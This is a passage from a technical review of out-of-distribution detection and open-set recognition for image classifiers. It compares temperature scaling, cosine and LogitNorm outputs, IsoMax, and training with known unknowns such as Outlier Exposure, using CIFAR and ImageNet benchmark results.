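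An unknown animal would probably produce the same pattern as the dog, so the gain should be smaller for unknowns that resemble the known classes. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unknowns. At the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known images, the false acceptance rate fell only from 84.1 to 81.1 per cent. When CIFAR-10 was the known data and patches of ImageNet photographs were the unknowns, it fell from 34.7 to 4.3 per cent.

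These results depend on both temperature and a second step, in which ODIN shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. This shift tends to raise the score more for known images. Liang and colleagues chose both $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from the same source as the test unknowns, which is impossible for unknowns that have not yet arrived.

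Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed that advantage by fixing $T$ at 1,000 and choosing $\varepsilon$ using only known images. The table gives AUROC in per cent for DenseNets. The tuned figures come from an earlier paper that used the same network design.

| Known data | Unknowns | Softmax at $T = 1$ | ODIN, tuned on unknowns | ODIN, tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
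| CIFAR-10 | Resized ImageNet images | 91.5 | 98.5 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Resized room and street scenes | 93.9 | 99.2 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 88.1 | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Resized ImageNet images | 76.4 | 85.2 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Resized room and street scenes | 78.2 | 85.5 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.1 | 93.8 | 85.6 |

With 100 classes, ODIN helped even when it wasn't tuned on unknowns. With ten classes, most of the gain disappeared without that tuning, and ODIN did slightly worse than the plain softmax on two of the three datasets.

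### Cosine outputs

A temperature applied after training cannot change the features. A scale that is present during training can, because it decides which examples still have a large loss and so continue to shape the network. In an ordinary layer, the network can undo a fixed scale by learning longer weights. A cosine output layer prevents this by discarding both lengths and multiplying by a scale $s$:

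$$g_i(x) = s \cos\theta_i .$$

The logits now lie between $-s$ and $s$, so $s$ limits the confidence. If an input matches its class perfectly and has a cosine of zero with every other class, its confidence is $e^s/(e^s + K - 1)$. The table gives this value for 1,000 classes, along with the confidence for a poor match, whose cosine with the best class is 0.2.

| Scale $s$ | Perfect match | Poor match |
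|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.997 |

At $s = 5$, even a perfect match has a loss of 2.05, so training keeps pushing on examples that it cannot improve. At $s = 64$, a poor match has almost no loss, so training has little reason to bring the features closer to the class direction, and an unknown with a cosine of 0.2 would also get a confidence of 0.997. To let a perfect match reach a confidence $p$, the scale must be at least

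$$s_{\min} = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p} .$$

For $p = 0.99$, this is 6.8 with ten classes and 11.5 with 1,000.

Some networks learn $s$ along with their weights, which avoids a search for its value. But once most examples are correctly classified, raising $s$ lowers the loss, so training tends to increase $s$, just as it tends to increase the length of ordinary logits.

Cosines also avoid the unlimited growth of the logits that Hein and colleagues found far from the data, because they cannot exceed 1 however long the feature vector becomes. An unknown can still point in the direction of a known class, though, and a cosine layer cannot use the feature magnitude to tell the two apart. (Training with known unknowns can reduce that magnitude too far, a problem known as magnitude collapse.)

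### A scale for each input

Hsu and colleagues let the network compute a different scale for every input. Their logit is a quotient,

$$g_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{BN}(w_r \cdot f(x) + b_r)\big) ,$$

where $h_i$ is a cosine, a negative squared distance or an ordinary linear output, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and BN is batch normalisation. The divisor $r(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all classes, so it acts as a temperature that depends on the input. To score familiarity, Hsu and colleagues drop the divisor and use the largest $h_i$.

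Their motivation is a rule of probability. A softmax gives the probability of a class on the assumption that the input belongs to one of the known classes, and that equals

$$\frac{P(\text{class } i \text{ and known})}{P(\text{known})} .$$

For an unknown, the numerator might be 0.09 and the denominator 0.1, which gives a confidence of 0.9. Looking at the numerator by itself would reveal the problem. Hsu and colleagues hope that $h_i$ will behave like the numerator and $r$ like the denominator. When a training example cannot reach a high $h_i$, the network can still lower the loss by making $r$ small. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees $h_i$ and $r$ will behave this way, because the training data contain no unknowns.

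The method worked well on small images. With cosines and the same pixel shifts as ODIN, it separated CIFAR-100 from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 95.9 per cent, compared with 85.6 for ODIN tuned without unknowns. Classification accuracy fell by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the accuracy of a ResNet-34 (a 34-layer convolutional network) fell from 78.5 to 75.8 per cent. Strong dropout, which switches off random features during training, narrowed the CIFAR-100 gap to about one point.

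The results were less encouraging in a test with larger photographs. Hsu and colleagues trained on photographs of 173 kinds of object from the DomainNet collection. With photographs of the other 172 kinds as unknowns, the method's AUROC was 69.8 per cent, compared with 75.1 for an ordinary softmax. With sketches of the *known* kinds, it was 84.5, compared with 75.5. The method was better than the softmax at detecting a change of style but worse at detecting a new class, which is what open-set recognition requires.

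### LogitNorm

Wei and colleagues remove the length of the logit vector from the loss altogether. Their method, LogitNorm, trains with

$$-\log \frac{e^{g_y/(\tau\|g\|)}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/(\tau\|g\|)}} ,$$

where $\|g\|$ is the length of the vector of all $K$ logits and $\tau$ is a constant. The softmax always receives a vector of length $1/\tau$, so lengthening the logits no longer lowers the loss and the network can improve only by turning them towards the correct class. At test time, Wei and colleagues drop the normalisation and apply an ordinary softmax to the raw logits.

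The constant $\tau$ has to be small. For a logit vector of length 1 with ten classes, the correct logit can exceed the average of the others by at most 1.054. With $\tau = 1$, the confidence during training cannot exceed 0.24, however good the features are. With $\tau = 0.04$, the value that Wei and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the largest possible gap is 26, so the confidence can come very close to 1.

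The comparison of LogitNorm with ordinary training used a Wide ResNet, with the largest softmax probability as the score for both. The figures are the percentages of unfamiliar images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known images.

| Unknowns | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 50.3 | 8.0 | 79.1 | 46.0 |
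| Textures | 64.1 | 28.6 | 84.1 | 70.7 |
| Photographs of places | 60.2 | 31.6 | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| Average of six datasets | 49.5 | 15.7 | 79.8 | 58.5 |

Closed-set accuracy stayed about the same. The gain is large and requires nothing extra at test time, but it almost vanishes in the hardest case, distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from photographs of places. None of the six datasets tests new classes from the same source as the known ones.

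According to *T2FNorm Train time Feature Normalization for OOD Detection in Image Classification* (2024), LogitNorm makes the vectors of known inputs longer relative to those of unknown inputs. That would explain why dropping the normalisation at test time helps, since a shorter vector then gives lower confidence. During training, T2FNorm normalises the feature vector instead of the logits. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two kinds of feature collapse in LogitNorm networks and changes the loss to prevent them.

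### IsoMax and the entropic scale

Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also train with one scale and test with another. Their IsoMax layer computes the distance from the feature vector to a learned prototype $m_i$ of each class, and training uses the probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-E_s\|f(x) - m_i\|}}{\sum_j e^{-E_s\|f(x) - m_j\|}} .$$

The *entropic scale* $E_s$ is 10 during training and 1 afterwards. Suppose there are ten classes and an input is 0.5 closer to its own class's prototype than to each of the others. The probability of its class is 0.94 during training and 0.15 at test time. The high scale lets the network reach a low loss with small differences in distance, and removing it leaves all the probabilities nearly equal. The familiarity score is the negative entropy of the test-time probabilities, which is highest when the distances differ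 most.

The layer uses plain distances rather than squared ones, so it does not reduce to a linear layer, unlike the prototype layer of Yang, Zhang and colleagues. Suppose the prototypes are at $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$. For a feature vector at $(4, 0)$, the two distances differ by 4 and the squared distances by 16. At $(4, 20)$, far from both prototypes, the squared distances still differ by 16, but the plain distances differ by only 0.4, so the probabilities are nearly equal. This does not happen in every direction. At $(20, 0)$, on the line through both prototypes, the plain distances still differ by 4.

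Macêdo and colleagues trained DenseNets on house numbers with scales of 1, 3 and 10. Detection improved with each increase and levelled off at about 10 on the datasets they tried. Accuracy hardly changed. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, had already chosen 10 after the same comparison. Leaving the scale in place at test time cancelled the benefit. Training at a scale of 1 and changing only the temperature afterwards, to either $T = 0.1$ or $T = 10$, did not match training at 10. This is good evidence that the training scale changes the features as well as the probabilities.

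With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as unknowns, the false acceptance rate was 22.9 per cent when 95 per cent of known inputs were accepted, against 67.9 for an ordinary softmax network. Scoring the ordinary network by entropy lowered its rate only to 66.9, so the score explains little of the improvement. With CIFAR-100, the rate fell only from 79.5 to 76.4 per cent, although the AUROC rose from 80.1 to 88.8. Closed-set accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the ordinary network's.

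The entropic scale does not work with every output layer. When Macêdo and colleagues combined it with cosines or ordinary linear outputs, accuracy dropped and detection was poor or erratic.

### High temperature during training

*Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) examines ordinary networks trained at a high temperature. Dividing the logits by 1,000 makes all the probabilities nearly equal at the start of training, so the network has to make its logits far larger to lower the loss.

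It can do so fastest by aligning its layers, so that each layer stretches the directions in which its input already varies most. These stretches multiply with depth. If eight layers each stretch one direction by a factor of 1.5 and another by 1.1, the first ends up about 26 times as long and the second about twice as long. A few directions then dominate the features. Each layer's gradients depend on the features it receives, so they are also confined to a few directions, which makes the collapse hard to reverse.

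Masarczyk and colleagues measure the collapse by the numerical *rank* of the logits, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary over a dataset. Earlier theory predicts a rank of $K - 1$ for a fully trained classifier, but a classifier with a much lower rank can still classify correctly. In principle, two dimensions are enough for any number of classes, because one can place the classes around a circle and multiply the cosines by a large enough number. For 1,000 evenly spaced classes, a scale of about 150,000 would give a perfect match a confidence of 0.9.

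They also measured how reusable the features are by training linear classifiers for a different dataset, one on each layer's output. In the table, "transfer loss" is the proportion by which the last layer's accuracy fell below the best layer's, and "high" means training with a high temperature.

| Network and training data | Rank, normal | Rank, high | Transfer loss, normal | Transfer loss, high |
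|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 9 | 29% | 54% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 99 | 72 | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 99 | 27 | 5% | 50% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 947 | 128 | 5% | 22% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 73 | 45 | 58% | 53% |

VGG-19, an older design without ResNet's shortcuts between layers, is an exception. Its logits are already very short before training, so it partly collapses at the normal temperature, and a higher one makes little difference to transfer. When Masarczyk and colleagues adjusted the temperature so that networks with different starting weights had matching initial logit lengths, the networks ended with similar ranks. This supports their view that the initial length of the logits, however it arises, drives the collapse. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a network, prevented the collapse.

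The rank does not fully explain the poorer transfer. On CIFAR-10 the rank is 9 in both cases, so it cannot reflect the difference in transfer. When Masarczyk and colleagues raised the training temperature of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the transfer loss rose from 10 per cent at $T = 1$ to 30 per cent at $T = 10$, while the rank stayed at 99. The rank then fell to 94 at $T = 100$ and to 57 at $T = 200$.

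However, collapsed features made unknowns easier to detect. Masarczyk and colleagues used NECO, a score that relies on the features of unknowns tending to be at right angles to those of the known classes. High-temperature training brought the average angle closer to 90 degrees. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Network | Known CIFAR-100, unknown CIFAR-10: normal | High | Known CIFAR-10, unknown CIFAR-100: normal | High |
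|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 87.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 62.4 | 76.4 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 92.4 | 94.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The two CIFAR datasets resemble each other, so this is a harder test than the one with house numbers. But the ResNets are poor detectors to begin with, and the gains for the pretrained transformer, by far the best detector of the three, are small. The comparison also uses only the NECO score, so it doesn't show that high-temperature training would help a classifier that rejects inputs by their softmax probability.

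Masarczyk and colleagues call the conflict between transfer and detection a fundamental trade-off. A plausible reason is that a network which keeps only the features that separate its known classes represents little else. Unknown inputs then fit none of the directions it uses, which makes them easier to detect, but the network also lacks features that a new task could use. Poor transfer may be acceptable for a classifier that will only ever recognise its known classes.

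Neither raising nor lowering the training temperature improves detection for every output layer and score. The advice to train at a high temperature seems to contradict IsoMax, whose scale of 10 is equivalent to a training temperature of 0.1, and LogitNorm, whose logits have length 25 from the first step. However, the methods are too different to compare directly, because IsoMax and LogitNorm detect unknowns from the softmax after removing the training scale, whereas NECO uses the features.

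Evidence from 2026 on whether collapse helps is indirect. *Don't Collapse Your Features* argues that CenterLoss, which pulls the features of each class towards a common centre, hurts detection. CenterLoss reduces the variation within each class, while high-temperature training reduces the number of directions shared by all classes, so both findings could be right. Macêdo and colleagues had found mixed effects from adding the same loss. For DenseNets with an ordinary softmax, it raised the correct rejection rate at 95 per cent acceptance from 22.3 to 30.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 90.1 to 88.0 per cent on house numbers.

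### Choosing the scale on validation data

Suppose an engineer has 100 known classes, wants a cosine output layer, and can tolerate a false acceptance rate of 5 per cent. To choose the scale, the engineer needs unknown inputs that are not used in the final test. If none are available, the engineer can train on 80 of the classes and treat the other 20 as unknown. Wei and colleagues used random noise as the unknown inputs when choosing $\tau$. This is convenient, but it gives little evidence of how well the classifier will reject unknowns that resemble the known classes.

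The formula for $s_{\min}$ gives a starting point. For a confidence of 0.99, it is 9.0 with 80 classes and 9.2 with 100, so a scale chosen with 80 should still suit the full set. The engineer trains networks at about half, one, two and four times this value, preferably with several random starts each, and measures them on held-out images. The results might look like this:

| Scale | Closed-set accuracy | Correct classification rate at 5% false acceptance |
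|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 38% |
| 10 | 78% | 46% |
| 20 | 78% | 49% |
| 40 | 78% | 41% |

A scale of 20 is the best choice here, unless repeated runs at the same scale differ by three points or more. Accuracy alone would not have been enough to choose between 20 and 40. The engineer then retrains on all 100 classes with $s = 20$. For LogitNorm, the search is the same with $1/\tau$ in place of $s$, but the software's default is worth checking. In the library pytorch-ood, *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.logitnorm* sets $\tau$ to 1, which limits a ten-class network to a confidence of at most 0.24 in training.

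If the network is already trained, the engineer only has to choose the temperature. The engineer can store the logits once, use them to compute the softmax score at temperatures of 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on up to 1,000, and compare the correct classification rates at 5 per cent false acceptance. If no temperature is clearly better than 1, there is no reason to use another.

Users who need meaningful probabilities require a separate temperature, fitted by cross-entropy on known-class images. The two temperatures are not interchangeable. At $T = 1{,}000$, all the scores of a 100-class network are close to 0.01, so a threshold of 0.5 chosen at $T = 1$ would reject almost every input.

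## Training with examples of what to reject

A classifier trained only on its known classes has no examples that show where those classes end. Known unknowns, which are training examples that belong to none of the classes, can fill this gap. Kardan and Stanley added one noise image to their one-digit networks, but a set of known unknowns can also contain thousands of photographs. The training loss then has to specify what the network should output for these examples.

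### Four losses

The simplest method gives the network one more output. With $K$ known classes it has $K+1$ outputs, and every known unknown gets the label $K+1$. The loss is the usual cross-entropy:

$$-\log p_y(x) \ \text{ for a known example}, \qquad -\log p_{K+1}(x) \ \text{ for a known unknown.}$$

The additional output resembles the extra logit that Cheng and colleagues fix at 0, except that the network learns its value. Palechor and colleagues exclude this output from the familiarity score. A high probability for "unknown" already forces the known-class probabilities down, and a low one does not mean that any particular known class fits.

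Known unknowns often outnumber the examples of each known class, so Palechor and colleagues multiply the loss for each class $c$ by $N/((K+1)N_c)$, where $K$ is the number of known classes, $N$ is the total number of training examples, and $N_c$ is the number in class $c$. The known unknowns count as one additional class. With ten known classes of 500 images each and 5,000 known unknowns, each image from a known class has a weight of 1.82 and each known unknown has a weight of 0.18. Palechor and colleagues later suspected that this weighting made the known unknowns count too little.

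Dhamija and colleagues object that an extra class forces the network to gather all unknowns, however different, in one region of feature space. Their *entropic open-set loss* keeps $K$ outputs and asks for equal probabilities on known unknowns:

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{for a known example} \\[2pt] -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x) & \text{for a known unknown.} \end{cases}$$

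With three classes, the loss for a known unknown is 1.61 when the predicted probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and reaches its minimum of 1.10 when they are equal.

If the output layer has no offsets, a feature vector of zero makes all the logits zero and so reaches this minimum. The loss therefore tends to shrink the features of known unknowns, although a large feature vector can also reach the minimum. For example, if the two classes have weight vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, the feature vector $(0, 5)$ gives both a logit of 5.

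The *Objectosphere loss* removes this freedom by adding a penalty on the feature magnitude:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \|f(x)\|,\ 0)^2 & \text{for a known example} \\[2pt] \|f(x)\|^2 & \text{for a known unknown.} \end{cases}$$

With $\xi = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, a feature vector of length 7 adds 0.09 to the loss of a known example and 0.49 to the loss of a known unknown. Dhamija and colleagues prove that, without offsets, only a zero feature vector minimises the loss for known unknowns. They also propose a *scaled* score, the softmax probability multiplied by the length of the feature vector.

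*Outlier Exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed, has nearly the same loss as the entropic open-set method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x)\Big] .$$

Hendrycks and colleagues trained finished CIFAR classifiers for ten more passes with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. These outliers are the known unknowns. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 for images and 1 for text. Their work was new mainly in the scale and variety of the data.

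### Results on small images

Dhamija and colleagues compared the losses on handwritten digits, using letters as known unknowns, and on CIFAR-10, using half of the broad categories of CIFAR-100 as known unknowns. The table gives the correct classification rate, in per cent, at a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent.

| Training | Digits; unknown Devanagari characters | CIFAR-10; unknown house numbers | CIFAR-10; the other half of CIFAR-100 |
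|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8 | 46.0 | 23.4 |
| Additional output | 75.3 | 48.0 | 34.3 |
| Entropic open-set | 95.8 | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| Objectosphere | 96.6 | 50.7 | 36.0 |
| Objectosphere, scaled score | – | 54.5 | 43.3 |

In the digit experiment, the entropic loss lowered the average feature magnitude from 32.3 to 1.5 for the Devanagari characters, but only from 94.9 to 50.1 for the digits. The gains on photographs were much smaller, and the entropic loss did worse than ordinary training when the unknowns were house numbers.

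Outlier Exposure also gave large gains on photographs. It raised the AUROC of the largest softmax probability, averaged over several sets of unknowns, from 89.3 to 97.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1 to 87.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adding a "reject" class but found it less competitive, so the early evidence favoured flattening the known-class probabilities instead.

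### Three ImageNet protocols

The classifiers in these experiments had few known classes, or were tested on unknowns that looked very different from the known classes. Palechor and colleagues used ImageNet for three harder tests, P1, P2 and P3. They chose the classes with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of meanings, so that the unknowns resemble the known classes more closely in each successive test.

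| Protocol | Known classes | Known unknowns | Unknowns in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dogs | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals |
| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same broad groups | 164 from the same broad groups |

The known unknowns in P1 and P2 are closer to the known classes than the test unknowns are. Rejection is easiest in P1, but classification is hard because the network has to tell 116 breeds of dog apart.

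Palechor and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each protocol in three ways: with ordinary training, with an additional output, and with the entropic loss. The last two methods were better than ordinary training at rejecting new images of the known-unknown classes. On classes absent from training, the entropic loss helped in P1, but neither method clearly helped in P2 or P3. The networks had learned to reject the known-unknown classes, but little of this ability carried over to other unknown classes.

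### Five training methods and five scores

Van den Bergh and colleagues returned to these protocols in 2026 to separate the effects of training and score. They compared five training methods: ordinary training, an additional output, Outlier Exposure, the Objectosphere loss and ARPL. ARPL uses no known unknowns and learns, for each class, a point that represents everything outside that class. They combined each method with five scores: the largest softmax probability, the largest logit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST. The largest logit, PostMax and GHOST are *magnitude-aware*, meaning they depend on the length of the feature vector.

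Their small test, CIFAR+50, uses four classes from CIFAR-10 as known classes, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 as known unknowns and another 50 as unknowns. All networks started from random weights, because pretraining might have included the unknown classes. The figures are areas under the open-set curve, in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR+50, softmax | P1, softmax | P2, softmax | P3, softmax | P1, GHOST | P2, GHOST | P3, GHOST |
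|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.4 | 75.6 | 64.9 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 69.1 | 78.8 |
| ARPL | 90.6 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| Additional output | 96.3 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 72.2 | 79.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.2 | 77.4 | 66.9 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 67.6 | 77.8 |
| Objectosphere | 96.2 | 77.7 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 68.1 | 78.3 |

On CIFAR+50, training with known unknowns raised the area under the curve by up to 5.9 points, and the choice of loss function made little difference. On the ImageNet protocols, with the softmax score, the gain was smaller, at about 2 points on P1 and between 2.0 and 3.6 on P2, and there was no gain on P3. A drop of at most 0.4 points is probably too small to call a reversal, especially as the CIFAR figures are averages over five runs and the ImageNet figures are not.

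The reversal is clearer with GHOST. Outlier Exposure scored 1.5 points lower than ordinary training on P2 and 1.0 lower on P3, while the additional output still scored 3.1 and 0.8 points higher. At a false acceptance rate of 10 per cent on P2, the network with the additional output classified 64.4 per cent of known images correctly, compared with 61.3 per cent for ordinary training and 57.9 per cent for Outlier Exposure. The additional output with a magnitude-aware score also did best on P2 with a Swin-B transformer, a different type of network.

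When training uses no known unknowns, the effects of the training method and the score add up. On P1, for example, replacing the softmax score with GHOST adds 1.5 points whether the network was trained in the ordinary way or with ARPL. When training does use known unknowns, the best score depends on the loss, so a score that works well on an ordinary network may make results worse after Outlier Exposure.

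### Magnitude collapse

Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the difference to the losses' effect on known classes that resemble the outliers. Outlier Exposure and the Objectosphere loss pull the features of known unknowns towards zero. If a known breed looks like one of these outliers, the network cannot shrink the outlier's features without also shrinking the breed's. This causes *magnitude collapse*, in which the features of some known classes end up near the origin and overlap with one another and with the unknowns, so no score can separate them.

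After training with these two losses on P3, the average feature magnitude of a class explained up to 38 per cent of the variation between classes in correct classification rate. On P1, it usually explained less than 10 per cent. On the small CIFAR tests, where both losses worked well, it explained up to 80 per cent, so a strong relation between magnitude and accuracy is not in itself a sign of damage.

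Average accuracy falls modestly. Closed-set accuracy on P3 was 84.6 per cent with Outlier Exposure and 84.9 per cent with the Objectosphere loss, compared with 85.7 per cent with ordinary training. The collapse affects some classes much more than others, which the average does not show.

The digit test by van den Bergh and colleagues shows this on simpler images. The 1 was classified correctly far less often than most other digits. The test used the letters *a* to *m* as known unknowns, and an *i* or an *l* can look exactly like a 1, and a *g* or a *q* like a 9. The table gives the correct classification rate for the digit 1, in per cent, at the threshold chosen on validation data.

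| Training | With the worst of the five scores | With the best |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| ARPL | 86.7 | 96.9 |
| Additional output | 67.0 | 94.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | 65.7 | 86.6 |
| Objectosphere | 58.1 | 88.7 |

The additional output also has this problem, and its worst result is almost as bad as that of Outlier Exposure. Unlike with Outlier Exposure, however, a suitable score reverses most of the drop. The digit 9 fits the explanation less well. Its features also shrank, but its rate was higher with the two shrinking losses (93.6 to 97.2 per cent) than with ordinary training (at most 91.9 per cent), so short features evidently do not always lead to rejection.

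### Why an additional output keeps the features long

Cross-entropy with an additional "unknown" output also rewards confident answers on known unknowns, because the probability of that output should approach one. Confidence requires a gap between logits, which is proportional to the feature magnitude if there are no offsets. With the 152 outputs of a P3 network, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of at least $\ln 99 = 4.6$ between the top two logits, and a gap of $\ln 99 + \ln 151 = 9.6$ is always enough. If each unit of feature magnitude adds 0.5 to the gap, the magnitude must be at least 9.2, and 19.2 is always enough. The network could lengthen its weight vectors instead of increasing the feature magnitude, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages that.

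Suppose a digit classifier has an additional output for unknown inputs, such as letters, and some 1s and *l*s are indistinguishable and equally common in training. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives such an image a probability of 0.5 for "1", 0.5 for "unknown" and 0 for the other nine digits. The logit for "1" must then be far above those of the other digits, which requires a long feature vector.

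With Outlier Exposure and $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is lowest when the network assigns probability 0.70 to "1" and 0.033 to each other digit. The logit for "1" then exceeds the others by only $\ln 21 = 3.0$, and a much shorter vector can produce that gap. The example also suggests why the choice of score matters so much for the additional output. The softmax probability of 0.5 would cause many genuine 1s to be rejected, although their logits remain high.

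Van den Bergh and colleagues report that PostMax, a magnitude-aware score, improves the network with the additional output by up to 8.3 points on P3. The closest match in their detailed results is operational accuracy, which rises 8.7 points, from 70.7 per cent with the softmax probability to 79.4 with PostMax. The area under the open-set curve rises only from 77.8 to 79.7 per cent, so most of the gain comes from a threshold that transfers better from the validation data to new unknowns. An ordinary network with PostMax reaches an operational accuracy of 79.1 per cent, so the benefit of training with known unknowns on P3 is small by this measure.

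### Earlier failures at scale

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that Outlier Exposure was the best training method on small benchmarks but did worse than ordinary training on large ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and the largest logit as the score, it raised the average AUROC over six other datasets from 94.4 to 98.6 per cent. On large benchmarks, including ImageNet and collections of birds, cars and aircraft, ordinary training averaged 82.7 per cent. Outlier Exposure averaged 78.9 per cent with photographs of places as training outliers and 71.5 per cent with photographs from YFCC15M, a large web collection.

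Wang and colleagues attribute the small-scale success to overlap in feature space between the outliers used with CIFAR-10 and the test unknowns. The places and web photographs were less like the unknowns in the large tests. Van den Bergh and colleagues reply that the data cannot be the whole cause, because the additional output did well on P2 and P3 with the same outliers that harmed the other two losses. Both explanations may be right, since Wang and colleagues did not test an additional output and used outliers far less like the known classes. Their average also includes scores for detecting corrupted or redrawn images of known classes, which an open-set classifier should still recognise.

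Koch, Riess and Köhler (2023), in *LORD*, ranked the losses in the opposite order. They trained several kinds of classifier on features from pretrained networks and found that the entropic open-set loss was a better choice than an additional output for a neural classifier. On a face recognition test with three images per known person, the classifier with an additional output labelled most inputs "unknown", because the 1,070 images of strangers formed a single class far larger than the others. The pretrained features also stayed fixed while the classifier trained, so the experiments could not test for feature collapse. The preference for an additional output therefore applies mainly to networks that learn their features while training on the outliers.

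### The price on known inputs

Koch and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between open-set and closed-set performance, because a classifier that assigns more space to "unknown" leaves less for new members of the known classes. The ImageNet results show that an additional output need not lower accuracy before any rejection. It raised closed-set accuracy from 74.0 to 76.9 per cent on P2 and left it practically unchanged on P3. The gain on P2 may have occurred because learning to tell hunting dogs from 31 similar breeds taught the network more about dogs.

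Training with examples of what to reject may lower accuracy more on known inputs whose appearance has changed, such as the dog in a raincoat from the first section. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them with Outlier Exposure. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by over 10 per cent on images of the known classes with a covariate shift.

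Tests can also overstate the benefit if their unknowns include classes that served as known unknowns in training. Koch and colleagues call such a test *biased*, and one whose unknowns are all new *unbiased*. In their biased face test, training with strangers raised the extreme value machine's correct classification rate by 30.6 percentage points at a false acceptance rate of 0.05 per cent. In the unbiased test, it brought no improvement at a false acceptance rate of 1 per cent. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, trains an additional output on the same kind of unknowns as it tests on, and accordingly treats the result as an upper bound on what is achievable. A biased test is appropriate where the same strangers will return, as Koch and colleagues suggest for an airport, but not for unlocking a phone.

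### How similar the outliers must be

Bendale and Boult's objection that no training set can contain every possible unknown applies to all these methods. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even a carefully chosen set may miss the fine distinctions of a particular task. The objection is not decisive, because experiments show that networks can also reject some inputs unlike their training outliers, though unevenly.

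Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained with letters as outliers also rejected CIFAR photographs, while one trained with CIFAR photographs did not learn to reject letters. A boundary close to the digits also excludes inputs far from them, whereas a distant boundary admits everything in between. The outliers therefore have to lie near the known classes, but they need not resemble the unknowns if those are further away. Hendrycks and colleagues also report that outliers unlike the unknowns can help. Training with natural photographs as outliers raised a house-number classifier's AUROC on emojis to 99.8 per cent, though it was already 96.4 per cent without them.

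Outliers that resemble the known data also need to be varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection hardly improved. In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting unknowns was 78.5 per cent with ten outlier classes, 85.1 with 30 and 85.3 with 50. The number of images mattered much less, since 50,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset worked almost as well as the full collection.

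Outliers can also be irrelevant, not just too few. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found random natural images uninformative for detecting defects in manufactured goods, where good and defective items differ only subtly. A large set of outliers from the right source doesn't guarantee success either. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers. When set to accept 95 per cent of known images, ordinary Outlier Exposure still accepted 69 per cent of the unknowns, and the paper's own method accepted 64 per cent.

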